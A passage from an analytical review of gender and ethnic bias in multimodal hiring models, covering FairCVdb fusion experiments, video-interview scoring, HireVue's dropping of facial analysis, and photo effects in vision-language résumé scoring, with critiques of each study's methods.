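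### Early and late fusion compared

The Madrid experiments all combined the channels inside one network. To test whether the method of combining them matters, Swati and colleagues trained a separate model for each channel and compared these with models that used early and late fusion. They ran every model with neutral, gender-biased and ethnicity-biased labels. The table gives the divergence between men's and women's scores with gender-biased labels and describes the other results.

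| Source of the scores | Gender divergence | Ethnicity, with ethnicity-biased labels | Fit to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.262 | Groups differ by design | – |
| Résumé fields | 0.011 | Groups closely aligned | Scores too low |
| Biography | 0.829 | No bias found | Two clusters, high and low |
| Photo | 1.842 | Largest bias: favors White applicants, penalizes Black ones | Almost everyone near the average with neutral labels |
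| Early fusion | 0.261 | Close to the labels | Lowest error |
| Late fusion | 0.481 | More biased than early fusion | Higher error than early fusion |

The results for single channels mostly follow from how the profiles were made. The divergence of 0.011 for the résumé fields is no larger than those Peña and colleagues found with neutral labels, so it is effectively zero. Swati and colleagues link this small divergence to the model's tendency to score everyone too low, but a simpler explanation is that the fields contain almost no information about gender.

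They also suggest that the biographies showed no ethnic bias because job-related words are less skewed by ethnicity than by gender. But the biographies could not have shown this bias, because the dataset's creators assigned them to profiles without regard to ethnicity. In real applications, a name, a birthplace or membership in a cultural association would often reveal ethnicity.

The photo model reproduced the planted pattern for ethnicity. It raised one group's scores, lowered another's and left Asian applicants' scores near the average. The photos are unrelated to the qualifications, so the model had no other information to use.

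### Why the photo has such a large divergence

With neutral labels, the photo model scored nearly everyone between 0.39 and 0.44. When the input contains no evidence about merit, giving everyone a typical score minimizes error. With gender-biased labels, the model minimizes error by giving people who look like women a lower typical score than people who look like men. Scores within each group still vary little, because they differ only with the model's uncertainty about each person's gender.

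Divergence depends on the gap relative to that spread, so the photo's 1.842 means the model separates men from women very clearly, but it doesn't measure how many points women lose. If the scores followed bell curves, a gap of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.052 and a gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0104 would both give about this figure.

The effect of a deduction from women's scores depends on how the employer uses the model. If a screening tool ranks applicants by photo alone, a tiny deduction would be enough to put most men above most women. In a late-fusion average, the same deduction could be trivial next to differences in the résumé scores.

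### Is early fusion fairer?

In Swati and colleagues' gender experiment, early fusion reproduced the discrimination planted in the labels almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.261 compared with 0.262 for the labels. Under the bell-curve approximation, an employer who invited the top 10 percent by early-fusion scores would pick about 27 women for every 100 men. With late fusion, the employer would pick about 16. Early fusion was less biased, but both figures are far below the usual warning threshold of 80. Swati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that early fusion has "significant potential" for accurate and fair systems, even when the labels are biased.

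The low error isn't evidence of fairness, because a model can achieve it by copying the biased labels. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, who ran their own experiments on the same data, treat error as a measure of how closely a model matches the biased labels, not of how correct it is. If the penalty were 0.2 for every woman and half of the applicants were women, a model that recovered everyone's neutral score perfectly would have an average error of 0.10 against the biased labels, and would look worse than one that copied the penalty.

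FairCVdb also contains the neutral scores, so researchers can measure how much training on biased scores reduces a model's ability to identify the best applicants. Peña and colleagues did this in 2025 for the models that received fields and biographies. They counted how many of the 500 applicants with the best neutral scores also appeared in a model's top 500. With BERT, one of the two text encoders, the model's top 500 included 78.2 percent of these applicants when it was trained on neutral scores and 71.2 percent when it was trained on gender-biased ones.

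Based on the reported percentages by gender, the model trained on biased labels chose 347 men and 153 women. Of these, 128 men and 16 women did not belong in the true top 500. The model left out 113 women and 31 men who did belong. The employer therefore got a shortlist that was less qualified as well as less equal, although the model did what it was trained to do.

Swati and colleagues could apply the same test to early and late fusion by measuring each model's error against the neutral scores. Early fusion might still have the lower error, because it probably ranks applicants of the same gender more accurately, but their published comparison doesn't establish this.

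With neutral labels, late fusion had the smallest gaps for both gender and ethnicity, while early fusion had the lowest error. The claim that early fusion is fairer therefore applies only to biased labels. Even then, as Swati and colleagues point out, the résumé fields alone had a much smaller gender gap than either form of fusion, and the biography alone did better than both with ethnicity-biased labels.

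### Why late fusion was more biased than its labels

Late fusion diluted the bias of the photo and the biography, but the fused scores' divergence was still nearly twice that of the labels. Swati and colleagues suggest that each channel's model learns its own bias and that these biases accumulate. But they describe the fused score as an average, and an average's gap in points cannot exceed that of the most biased channel.

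A loss of spread is a more likely explanation. The figures in the next table are invented, except for those in the last column. The table is based on bell curves and on channels that are uncorrelated within each gender.

| Source of the scores | Gap in points | Standard deviation within each gender | Resulting divergence | Published divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.262 |
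| Résumé fields | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Biography | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.829 |
| Photo | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 1.842 |
| Average of the three channels | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.481 |

In this example, averaging cuts the gap to less than half of that in the labels. But it cuts the spread of scores to a third, because each channel reflects only some of the qualifications, or none, and contributes only a third of the result. Women therefore lose fewer points than under the labels, but each lost point moves them down more places in the ranking. Other combinations of gaps and spreads could produce the same divergences, so the table shows only that the explanation is possible.

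If that is correct, the problem comes more from the equal weights than from late fusion itself. The photo receives a third of the weight although it contains no evidence of merit. A final step that learned its weights from neutral labels could reduce the photo's weight to almost zero. If the labels were gender-biased, the photo would help predict them, so the final step might keep using it and reproduce the penalty, as early fusion did.

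The profiles also barely test early fusion's main advantage, which is that it can interpret one channel in light of another. The neutral score is a sum in which each qualification's contribution doesn't depend on the others. No biography explains a gap in the résumé fields, because the two are unrelated. A comparison on real applications could show a larger accuracy advantage for early fusion, and could also reveal biased combinations of clues that these profiles don't contain.

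### From synthetic profiles to real hiring

Researchers use invented profiles partly because they have few alternatives. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo reviewed existing collections in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) and found that most are private or lack protected attributes. One public collection has 230,000 real CVs, some of which mention age, gender or religion, but they come mainly from the IT sector. Saldivar and colleagues asked people in Europe to donate CVs, received 1,211, and modeled 1,730 synthetic CVs on them. The synthetic CVs contain no photos, names or biographies, so they cannot replace FairCVdb for studying fusion.

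Experiments with a planted penalty provide good evidence about mechanisms. They show that a network can detect gender in a photo or a biography without being explicitly trained to, and that it will use gender if this helps to predict the labels. The photos and biographies are real, so this result is more likely to carry over to actual applications. However, real applicants' biographies may contain other clues, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys expect real CVs to be noisier and their proxies harder to predict.

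The size of the effects carries over much less well, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) even lets users set it. Men took 72.9 percent of the top places, but that figure depends on the chosen penalty, the network and the cutoff, and is not an estimate of discrimination by any employer. Real bias is also unlikely to be a constant deduction. An interviewer might penalize women only for senior posts, or only those who mention children, and a model would need more than a photo to learn such a rule.

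Fairness is easier to judge in FairCVdb than in practice, because the dataset gives men and women equal qualifications by design, so any sizable gap in their scores must be an error. Saldivar and colleagues argue that useful synthetic data should match real data in how traits are distributed and how they vary together. In real records, women may have less recorded experience because earlier employers discriminated against them or they took time off to care for children. The résumé fields would then contain a gender gap, and an employer could not assume that relying on those fields alone removes the bias, as one can with FairCVdb.

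## What happens when words, voice and face are scored together in video interviews?

By design, a face photo in FairCVdb contains no evidence of merit. In a recorded interview, the words, voice and face all come from one person answering the same questions, and each may be evidence of how well that person would do the job. But nobody knows the fair score, so Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, used the judgment of trained raters in its place. They compared models that received the words, the voice, the face or all three.

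### The mock interviews

The researchers recruited 733 people, mostly upper-level undergraduates, for a simulated hiring study. Each person recorded one- to three-minute answers to six questions for a generic team-leader job. Research assistants with one or two hours of training watched the interviews, with at least three and usually four assigned to each. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether the person would perform well. The hireability score is the average of these ratings. It correlated only weakly with tests of general mental ability (0.15) and verbal ability (0.22), so a model that predicts it well is predicting raters' impressions, which may differ from performance at work.

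More women than men took part, so the researchers selected 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings differed by no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The top tenth by ratings contained equal numbers of men and women, so a gap in a model's selections must come from a later step. But matching doesn't make the ratings fair. If the raters undervalued women, each woman in the sample would be more able than the men with the same rating.

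Software turned each interview into about 5,650 measures of word use, 125 of the voice (such as loudness and pitch) and 250 of facial expression and body movement. A random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, learned to predict hireability from these measures. The combined model used all of them as a single input, an approach called early fusion. Booth and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, each with a different split of participants into training and test groups.

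### Fusion compared with each channel

Accuracy in the table is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings. Gender predictability is the AUROC of a separate forest trained to predict gender from the same measures. The adverse impact ratio is calculated as if an employer selected the top 10 percent.

| Channel | Accuracy | Gender predictability | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Adverse impact ratio |
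|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding the voice and face to the words raised accuracy by only 0.01 and made all three other measures worse. Booth and colleagues conclude that combining channels increased bias and reduced fairness compared with the words alone. On each of the three measures that worsened, the combined model fell between the best and worst single channel, so the biases were diluted rather than compounded. An employer who already scores transcripts would lose fairness by adding the video, but one who scores only faces would get much better accuracy and a better ratio by adding the words and voice.

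The results also show that gender predictability is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from voice, yet the voice model's ratio was as good as the word model's. Gender was harder to predict from faces, but the face model had by far the worst ratio. Booth and colleagues suggest that the face model's low accuracy may explain why its accuracy differed between men and women.

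### How much of the gap could be chance?

The ratio in this study is the smaller selection rate divided by the larger, so it can never exceed 1, and any chance imbalance lowers it. If an employer picked 52 of the 524 people by lottery instead of taking the top tenth, the average ratio would be about 0.82, and about 46 percent of lotteries would give a ratio below 0.8. Booth and colleagues do not make this calculation.

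The ratio of 0.87 for words and for voice is therefore no worse than a lottery's. The combined model's 0.76 corresponds to between 29 and 30 places for one gender and between 22 and 23 for the other. The drop from 0.87 to 0.76 shifts fewer than two places from one gender to the other, and about 31 percent of lotteries would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 22. The face model's 0.52 corresponds to about 34 places against 18, which would occur in only about 3 percent of lotteries. The evidence of unequal selection is thus much stronger for the face model than for the combined model.

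The combined model was more accurate for women in all 100 trials, but this does not remove this uncertainty, because every trial used the same 524 people. The trials show that the result does not depend on how the researchers divided the data, but they don't show whether it would recur with other applicants. With 262 people in each group, the difference between two correlations of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a difference of 0.09 is well within the range of chance. Even the face model's difference of 0.15 is less than two standard errors from zero. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that results would vary at least as much across other studies as they did across these trials.

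### Two attempts to remove gender

The first remedy was to standardize each measure within each gender by subtracting that gender's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A man's pitch, for example, then counted as high or low only in comparison with other men's. This partly worked for the voice, where gender predictability fell from 0.99 to 0.69, and the face, where it fell from 0.79 to 0.58, but for words it rose from 0.73 to 0.99.

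Booth and colleagues link the failure to known differences in how men and women use language, but this doesn't explain why gender became easier to predict. A likely reason is that most people never use most of the words on the list, so their raw value for those words is 0 whatever their gender. Suppose a word has an average frequency of 0.03 among women, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.02 among men, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After the adjustment, a woman who never used the word has a value of −0.5 and a man who never used it has −0.4, so a model can tell them apart. Pitch has no such shared value, so adjusting it removes information about gender without adding a new clue.

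The adjustment had little effect on the combined model's outcomes. Its ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.81, about the average for random selection, and its accuracy difference rose from 0.09 to 0.10. An employer in the United States could not use the method, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by group.

For the second remedy, the researchers trained a forest to predict gender, deleted the ten measures that helped it most, and repeated this until none remained. They kept the set of measures that gave gender predictions closest to chance.

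| Channel after removal | Accuracy | Gender predictability | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Face | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Combined | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The combined model now looks fair on all three measures, and Booth and colleagues say it best balances accuracy, bias and fairness. But the removal left about 3,760 word features, 8 voice features and practically no face features, so the combined model is essentially a words-only model with a smaller vocabulary. The face model's ratio of 0.80 is also weak evidence of fairness, since a model with almost no information selects candidates nearly at random.

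Leaving out the voice and face altogether would have been a simpler repair. The original words-only model has the same ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.45 instead of 0.38. Its accuracy difference is 0.04 instead of 0.00, but the sample is too small to tell those two figures apart. The words-only model is not blind to gender, however, and an employer might want that blindness for its own sake. Deleting measures may also achieve less blindness than the table suggests, because the researchers chose which ones to delete using the same people on whom they tested the result.

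### Which gender gained?

A ratio that always divides the smaller selection rate by the larger doesn't show which group was selected less often. In the same team's companion study, described earlier, men and women were not matched. The model selected women at a higher rate than men, although selection based on human ratings had given both groups a rate of 10 percent.

Booth and colleagues also found larger gender gaps in the model's scores than in the ratings. Women's hireability was 0.11 standard deviations above men's in the ratings and 0.37 above in the model's scores. The gaps grew for all six other traits they measured too. Emotional stability was the only one of these that favored men, whose lead rose from 0.36 to 0.66.

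Some of this growth reflects the narrow range of the model's scores. If a model's scores correlate at 0.43 with the ratings, as this one's did for hireability, and have the smallest squared error possible at that correlation, they have about 43 percent of the ratings' spread. A gap of 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings would then become about 0.26 in the model's scores, even if it stayed the same in points. The remaining increase could come from further loss of spread, from chance or from the model giving extra weight to clues about gender. The study tested only the combined model, so it doesn't show whether combining the inputs caused any of the increase.

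### Fifteen-second clips

Most other research in this area uses ChaLearn First Impressions, a collection of 10,000 clips in which people speak to a camera for 15 seconds, possibly on any subject. Crowd workers watched pairs of clips and judged which person seemed, for instance, more extroverted or more worth inviting to an interview. According to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), the workers perceived 86 percent of the people in the clips as White, 11 percent as Black and 3 percent as Asian.

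Yan, Huang and Soleymani used these clips in a 2020 study of personality assessment. *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022) summarizes the study as finding different patterns of bias in different channels, with further bias from the fusion step. Booth and colleagues also found differences between channels. "Further bias" could mean more bias than in the least biased channel, the average channel or every channel. Only the last would be compounding.

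*Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) gives enough detail to compare two versions of a neural network. One received only the face. The other received the face, background, voice and a transcript, and combined them in shared layers. The table shows how many clips from each group were in each version's top 200 for the interview score. The counts follow from the published selection ratios and the group sizes.

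| Source of the ranking | Clips of men in the top 200 | Clips of Black people in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in proportion to the dataset | 83 | 25 |
| Crowd workers' judgments | 58 | 13 |
| Face only | 33 | 8 |
| All channels | 42 | 3 |

Both versions favored women more than the crowd workers had, and both selected fewer Black people. Adding the other channels to the face reduced the gender gap but widened the racial one, though the racial difference amounts to five clips. With a fixed cutoff score instead of a top 200, the gender result reversed slightly. Mujtaba and Mahapatra also chose the cutoffs where bias was most pronounced, so the figures overstate the bias at a typical cutoff.

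They do not report selections for the voice or the transcript alone, but the average scores suggest that combining the inputs diluted the gender bias. Women's average lead was 0.023 with the face, 0.025 with the voice and 0.024 with everything combined. The gap between White and Black people was 0.048 with the face, 0.012 with the voice and 0.048 with everything, so adding the less biased voice did not reduce it.

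The transcript model had no gap for any group because it had learned almost nothing from the words in these clips and gave nearly everyone a score of about 0.507. In the longer mock interviews, by contrast, words were the most accurate channel and among the fairest. An employer who reads that "text is the least biased channel" should check whether the text model can tell candidates apart.

### Changing the face and keeping the voice

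Mujtaba and Mahapatra also used an image generator to edit the faces in the videos, for example to make men look like women, while leaving the voice and words unchanged. This shows how much the face contributes to the combined score. After the edits, the number of clips of men in the top 200 rose from 34 to 140 in the face-only model and from 47 to 112 in the full model. The unchanged voice and words reduced the effect of the face, but changing the face alone still turned a large disadvantage into an advantage.

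When the researchers edited Black people's faces to look White or Asian, their number in the top 200 rose from 8 to 27 in the face-only model but only from 11 to 12 in the full model. Other channels, such as the speaker's voice, may have kept scores low in the full model even when the face changed.

The editing is too imprecise to establish this. A separate classifier still recognized 68 percent of the edited Black faces as Black, compared with 92 percent before editing. Edited men also did better than real women, which suggests that the generator changed more than gender, perhaps by smoothing the skin. A version of the full model that used reconstructed but unedited faces put 11 clips of Black people in the top 200, compared with 3 in the original. Since image processing alone can nearly quadruple the number, a change from 11 to 12 is little evidence either way.

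### Bias in the ratings

All of these models learn from human judgments, and an applicant's appearance may bias those judgments. Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, looked for such bias in 1,887 answers from simulated interviews for an entry-level office job. Five people had rated each answer, and two others then labeled each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and visible facial marks, along with the room and the wall behind them.

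A random forest given only these labels, with no information about what the person said, predicted whether an answer had received an above-average rating with an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of above-average answers the model found. A neural network given the actual video and audio features scored 0.73, and calling every answer above average would have scored 0.68. Combining the network's predictions with the labels raised the score to 0.77.

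Wallpaper and looks appear to predict an interview rating as well as the interview does, possibly because the researchers split the data by answer rather than by person. Each person answered up to eight questions, and a particular combination of age, weight, accent and wall can nearly identify someone. The random forest could therefore learn that a person had done well on seven questions and predict success on the eighth, even if the wall had not influenced any rater. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested new answers from known people and that the results may not carry over to new people. They also note that some labels could stand in for a relevant quality that their video and audio features missed. Repeating the analysis with all of each person's answers in either the training or the test data would distinguish memorization of individuals from a general bias.

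Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, tried to prevent bias in the ratings. They worked for Aspiring Minds, a company that sells hiring assessments, and collected 5,845 videos from 810 job seekers in the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere. Raters of several ethnic backgrounds scored social skills such as confidence and positive emotion, with at least five raters per video, and could choose "cannot say". Models that used the face and voice then had similar errors across genders and races, apart from one borderline difference by race.

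The safeguards are better than using a single group of raters, but they cannot guarantee fair ratings. The researchers removed raters who disagreed too much with the others, assuming that consensus approximates an unbiased view. If most raters share a prejudice, this step removes those who don't share it. Similar errors across groups would then mean that the models reproduce the prejudice equally accurately for each group.

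### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue, one of the largest vendors of video interviews, had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers by early 2021 (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*). Facial expressions once accounted for 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score and language for the rest, according to company figures cited in *In re HireVue* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit. EPIC filed a complaint about the product with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, arguing that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

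In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed the facial component. It said that advances in language processing had made words more predictive and that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". This agrees with the mock interviews, in which adding both face and voice to the words raised accuracy by 0.01. HireVue's reason concerned accuracy, not fairness, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company maintained that an audit had found no bias in its software.

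Outside pressure may also have played a part. EPIC (2021) points out that the announcement came a year after its complaint and that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry. By Maurer's account, HireVue had already stopped using the feature in March 2020, though the company's own statement limits that change to new assessments. March 2020 was still after the complaint, so the dates fit either explanation. In January 2022, an Illinois resident filed a proposed class action accusing HireVue of illegally collecting facial data, the law firm Paul Hastings reported.

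### After the face: speech and disability

Once a vendor stops scoring faces, the score depends more on the transcript. Speech recognition usually produces that transcript, as it did in the companion study by Booth and colleagues, and it makes more errors for some speakers than for others. In the face-swap experiment described earlier, both recognizers had higher error rates on Indian-accented recordings than on US-accented ones. A system that scores only words can therefore still be biased by a speaker's voice. Booth and colleagues could not have detected this in the mock interviews because they compared only men and women.

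Deaf applicants and people with speech disabilities face a more severe form of the same problem. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for promotion after a video interview. They alleged that automated speech systems work less well for deaf speakers and speakers of some English dialects. HireVue rejected the complaint and denied that Intuit had used an AI-based assessment in her case. If HireVue is right, the case concerns the interview platform's accessibility more than automated scoring.

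Researchers have begun to include accent in their tests. Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used 233 videos that people had rated for the speaker's confidence, and found that standard methods of reducing bias improved results for groups defined by gender, race, age and perceived accent. However, these videos are research data, like the mock interviews and the 15-second clips, and a commercial product may use different channels and weights.

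Mujtaba and Mahapatra designed their face-editing method for outsiders who can submit videos to a commercial system but cannot inspect it, though so far they have applied it only to a model they trained themselves. Because the method leaves the sound unchanged, it would not detect the bias that matters most in a system that scores transcripts. To test for that bias, an auditor could have people with different accents and speech disabilities record the same answers, then compare the transcripts and scores. If the scores differ but become equal when the auditor submits a corrected transcript, the speech recognizer caused the gap.

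## Does a photo change how vision-language models score a résumé?

The hiring models described so far were trained on past scores or ratings. An employer can skip that training by giving a general-purpose model a job description and a résumé and asking for a score. A large language model takes the résumé as text. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text and answers in text, can take a picture of the page, with or without a photo of the applicant.

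For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) had four vision-language models score the same résumés with and without a photo. For each model, they compared men with women and White with non-White applicants in five occupations, making 40 comparisons in total. In 35 of these, adding the photo changed the gap between the groups by less than half a point out of 100. In one of the other five, it changed the gap by seven points.

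### Résumés built from population data

Many earlier tests took a fixed résumé and changed only the name. That breaks the real links between traits, such as the difference in education between male and female nurses. To keep those links, Yu and colleagues sampled workers aged 18 to 44 from a US Census Bureau survey, along with their gender, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and drew first names from Social Security records for people of the same gender and age, and surnames from census figures for each race.

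Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé. Education determined the degrees listed, and experience determined the number of jobs. School names, majors and job descriptions were drawn at random from a pool for each occupation. This produced 60,884 résumés: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and 5,910 for construction laborers. An image generator made portraits to match each person's gender, race and age.

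Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored the résumés as text. Four vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored them as images, with and without portraits. The three formats, with four models each, five occupations and two protected attributes, gave 120 cases.

### Three routes from gender to a score

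A path-specific effect is the part of a protected attribute's effect that passes through one chosen route. Yu and colleagues separate three routes by which gender can affect a score: through qualifications (education and experience), through proxies (name and state), or directly, which covers any other route, such as a face in a photo. The invented scores below show how the calculation works.

| Applicants | Qualifications typical of | Names and states typical of | Average score |
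|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | Women | 70 |
| Men | Women | Women | 72 |
| Men | Men | Women | 74 |
| Men | Women | Men | 69 |
| Men | Men | Men | 70 |

The direct effect is the difference between the first two rows, 2 points in favor of men. The effect of qualifications depends on the names that accompany them. Switching to men's qualifications adds 2 points with women's names (72 to 74) but only 1 with men's names (69 to 70), so the method takes the average, 1.5. Switching to men's names and states costs 3 points with women's qualifications and 4 with men's, an average of −3.5. The three effects add up to the total:

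2 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0

An audit of average scores would find no gap here, even though men lose 3.5 points because of their names and states. US law may allow a gap that comes from job-related qualifications but not one that comes from names. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which attributes are job-related is a judgment that could differ between countries and jobs.

The middle rows of the table describe people who are rare or don't exist, such as men with women's names, so the researchers estimated the averages in those rows with a statistical model. They called an effect significant if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

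### What the models did

Of the 80 cases without photos, 49 had a significant direct effect. In 6 of all 120 cases, the direct effect and the indirect effect (through qualifications and proxies together) offset each other enough that the total effect was not significant. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 of the 120 cases, and those effects were in opposite directions in 38 of the 53. For example, when Llama scored accountants, qualifications favored men by 2.0 points, while names and states favored women by 3.0.

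Yu and colleagues report that adding a photo noticeably enlarged the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs. They don't say what criterion they used, but the count matches the number of gender pairs in which the effect became significant. Their full results also cover the other 12 pairs and the 20 pairs for race.

| Direct effect when the photo was added | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Became significant | 8 | 8 |
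| Stopped being significant | 4 | 2 |
| Significant both times, larger with the photo | 4 | 5 |
| Significant both times, smaller with the photo | 4 | 2 |
| Never significant | 0 | 3 |

The photo therefore also changed direct effects that models already had. In two of the gender pairs and four of the race pairs, a significant effect changed direction. The largest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction laborers, where the direct effect in favor of men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. No other direct gender effect with a photo reached 2 points.

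### What can a direct effect be without a photo?

Yu and colleagues suggest that the 49 direct effects arise because models infer gender or race from names, education and other details, then use the inference in scoring. But their own definitions count names as proxies, so an effect that depends on the name is a proxy effect rather than a direct one. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés with identifying details removed, also cautions that a model may infer a trait without using it.

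There can be no true direct effect in these cases, because the rules generate the résumé text only from the measured attributes and from random choices unrelated to gender or race. A man and a woman with the same name, age, state, education and experience would get résumés from the same set of possible texts, so their average scores would be the same. Chance alone would produce about 4 significant results in 80 tests, but there were 49, so they must have a systematic cause.

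A likely cause is that the researchers simplified the attributes before estimating the effects. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, surnames into three racial categories and a neutral one, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. The models scored the original résumés, but the statistical method used only the broad categories.

This can make the method report a direct effect that doesn't exist. For example, the middle education category includes both associate's and bachelor's degrees. Suppose 60 percent of the male nurses in that category have a bachelor's degree, compared with 50 percent of the women, and a model gives 10 more points for a bachelor's than for an associate's. The men will average 1 point more than the women. Because the method treats their education as equal, it counts the extra point as a direct effect of gender,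 even if the model doesn't use gender at all.

Names cause the same problem. A first name counts as neutral unless about three quarters or more of the people with it are of one gender. A name that is 70 percent male and one that is 70 percent female therefore both count as neutral, even though men more often have the first and women the second. If a model responds to that difference, the method again counts part of the response as direct.

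Men and women also share few names. To estimate how men with women's names would score, we have to rely on the few men who have such names or extrapolate from the rest, which makes the estimates less precise. For GPT-4o's scores of accountants without photos, the confidence interval for the direct effect of gender is six times as wide as the one for the total effect.

None of this proves that grouping produced all 49 results. Yu and colleagues propose, as future work, testing their method on models with a known bias planted in one route. A scorer that awards points only for degrees would be a simple first test. If the method found a direct effect of gender in its scores, the method would be wrong.

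### A cleaner measure of the photo

With a photo, gender and race can have a true direct effect on the score, because the face reveals them independently of the text. The estimated direct effect may still include the error from grouping. The total effect avoids this error, since calculating it requires no information about names or education. The résumés are the same in both formats, so any change in the total effect comes from the photo.

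By this measure, the photo moved scores toward men in 15 of 20 comparisons and toward non-White applicants in 17 of 20. GPT-4o's scores moved toward non-White applicants in all five occupations. Apart from the seven-point change for construction laborers, the largest shift was 1.1 points.

Adding a photo can reverse which group a model favors while barely changing the size of the gap. When GPT-4o scored accountants without photos, it favored White applicants by 0.31 points. With photos, it favored non-White applicants by 0.30 points. An auditor who compared only the sizes of the two gaps would miss this reversal.

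How much half a point matters depends on the spread of scores, and a comparison of averages doesn't show how many people would gain or lose an interview. The 40 comparisons also overlap heavily, since they come from four models and one image generator.

The generator may have given some groups more favorable portraits. Yu and colleagues used automated classifiers to check that the portraits showed the intended gender and race, but didn't control hairstyle, glasses or other aspects of appearance. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), which tested seven multimodal models on more than 900 faces, found strong evidence that attractiveness affects the models' decisions and interacts with gender, age and race. Part of the apparent gender effect could therefore come from how attractive the generator made men and women look.

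### Were the six hidden biases real?

The six cases with opposite effects and no significant total look like masking. None of them involved a photo, so they don't show a face offsetting a text. This is only weak evidence that photos make such cases rarer, because if six cases fell at random among the 120, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none had a photo.

A total that is not statistically significant may still differ from zero. Mistral's estimated total for construction laborers was 0.24 points in favor of men, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.58. InternVL2's total for the same occupation, without photos, was only 0.07, but it was significant because its interval was narrower. To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it. All six totals would pass with a margin of 0.6 points, but only one with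 a margin of 0.1.

The opposite effects are more doubtful than the small totals. In the invented example, the direct effect is 72 − 70 and the indirect effect is 70 − 72, so both depend on the estimate of 72. If the true figure were 70, the method would produce a false direct effect of +2 and a false indirect effect of −2, but the total of 0 would still be correct. This error would look the same as masking. A true direct effect is impossible without a photo, so going by Yu and colleagues' description, such errors probably explain these six cases.

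The effects of names and states and of qualifications could still mask each other. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, the estimates were −0.88 points for the direct effect, −0.78 for names and states, and +1.63 for qualifications, a total of −0.03. If the "direct" effect really came from names, then names and states favored women by 1.66 points and almost exactly offset men's advantage from qualifications. But if part of it came from how education was grouped, both opposing effects were smaller.

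### The same biography with a different face

Changing only the face avoids these estimation problems. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used editing software to make ten versions of each photo, one for every combination of two genders and five ethnic groups, while preserving the clothing, pose and background. They paired every portrait with each of 50 biographies for its occupation, with no names or gendered pronouns, and asked models to recommend a salary.

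Changing only the face could change the salary recommended by all three models with reported results (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B). The direction depended on the model and the occupation. Race gaps were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for non-White faces. In other occupations, the gaps shrank or reversed. Gender gaps were usually smaller than race gaps.

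When the models chose a salary bracket from only a portrait and an occupation, they consistently placed men in higher brackets. The biography may have made the effect of the face less uniform, but the two tasks also required different kinds of answers. Chen and colleagues caution that the edits may have changed apparent age or expression slightly along with race and gender.

It is harder to tell whether a photo triggers more bias than a written description. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to write stories for users whose gender was either stated in text or visible in a photo. The gender bias score was 21.4 for a text-only Qwen2.5 model and 27.3 for its vision-language counterpart with photos. The two models also had different training, so the photos may not have caused the higher score, and writing a story is very different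 from judging an applicant.

### Equal treatment and unfounded judgments

A model that treats all groups alike can still be wrong to judge people from their faces. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare for each of 1,505 real faces. Most of the 38 multiple-choice questions were about something a face cannot reveal, such as whether a person in healthcare is a doctor or a nurse, so the right answer was "Cannot tell".

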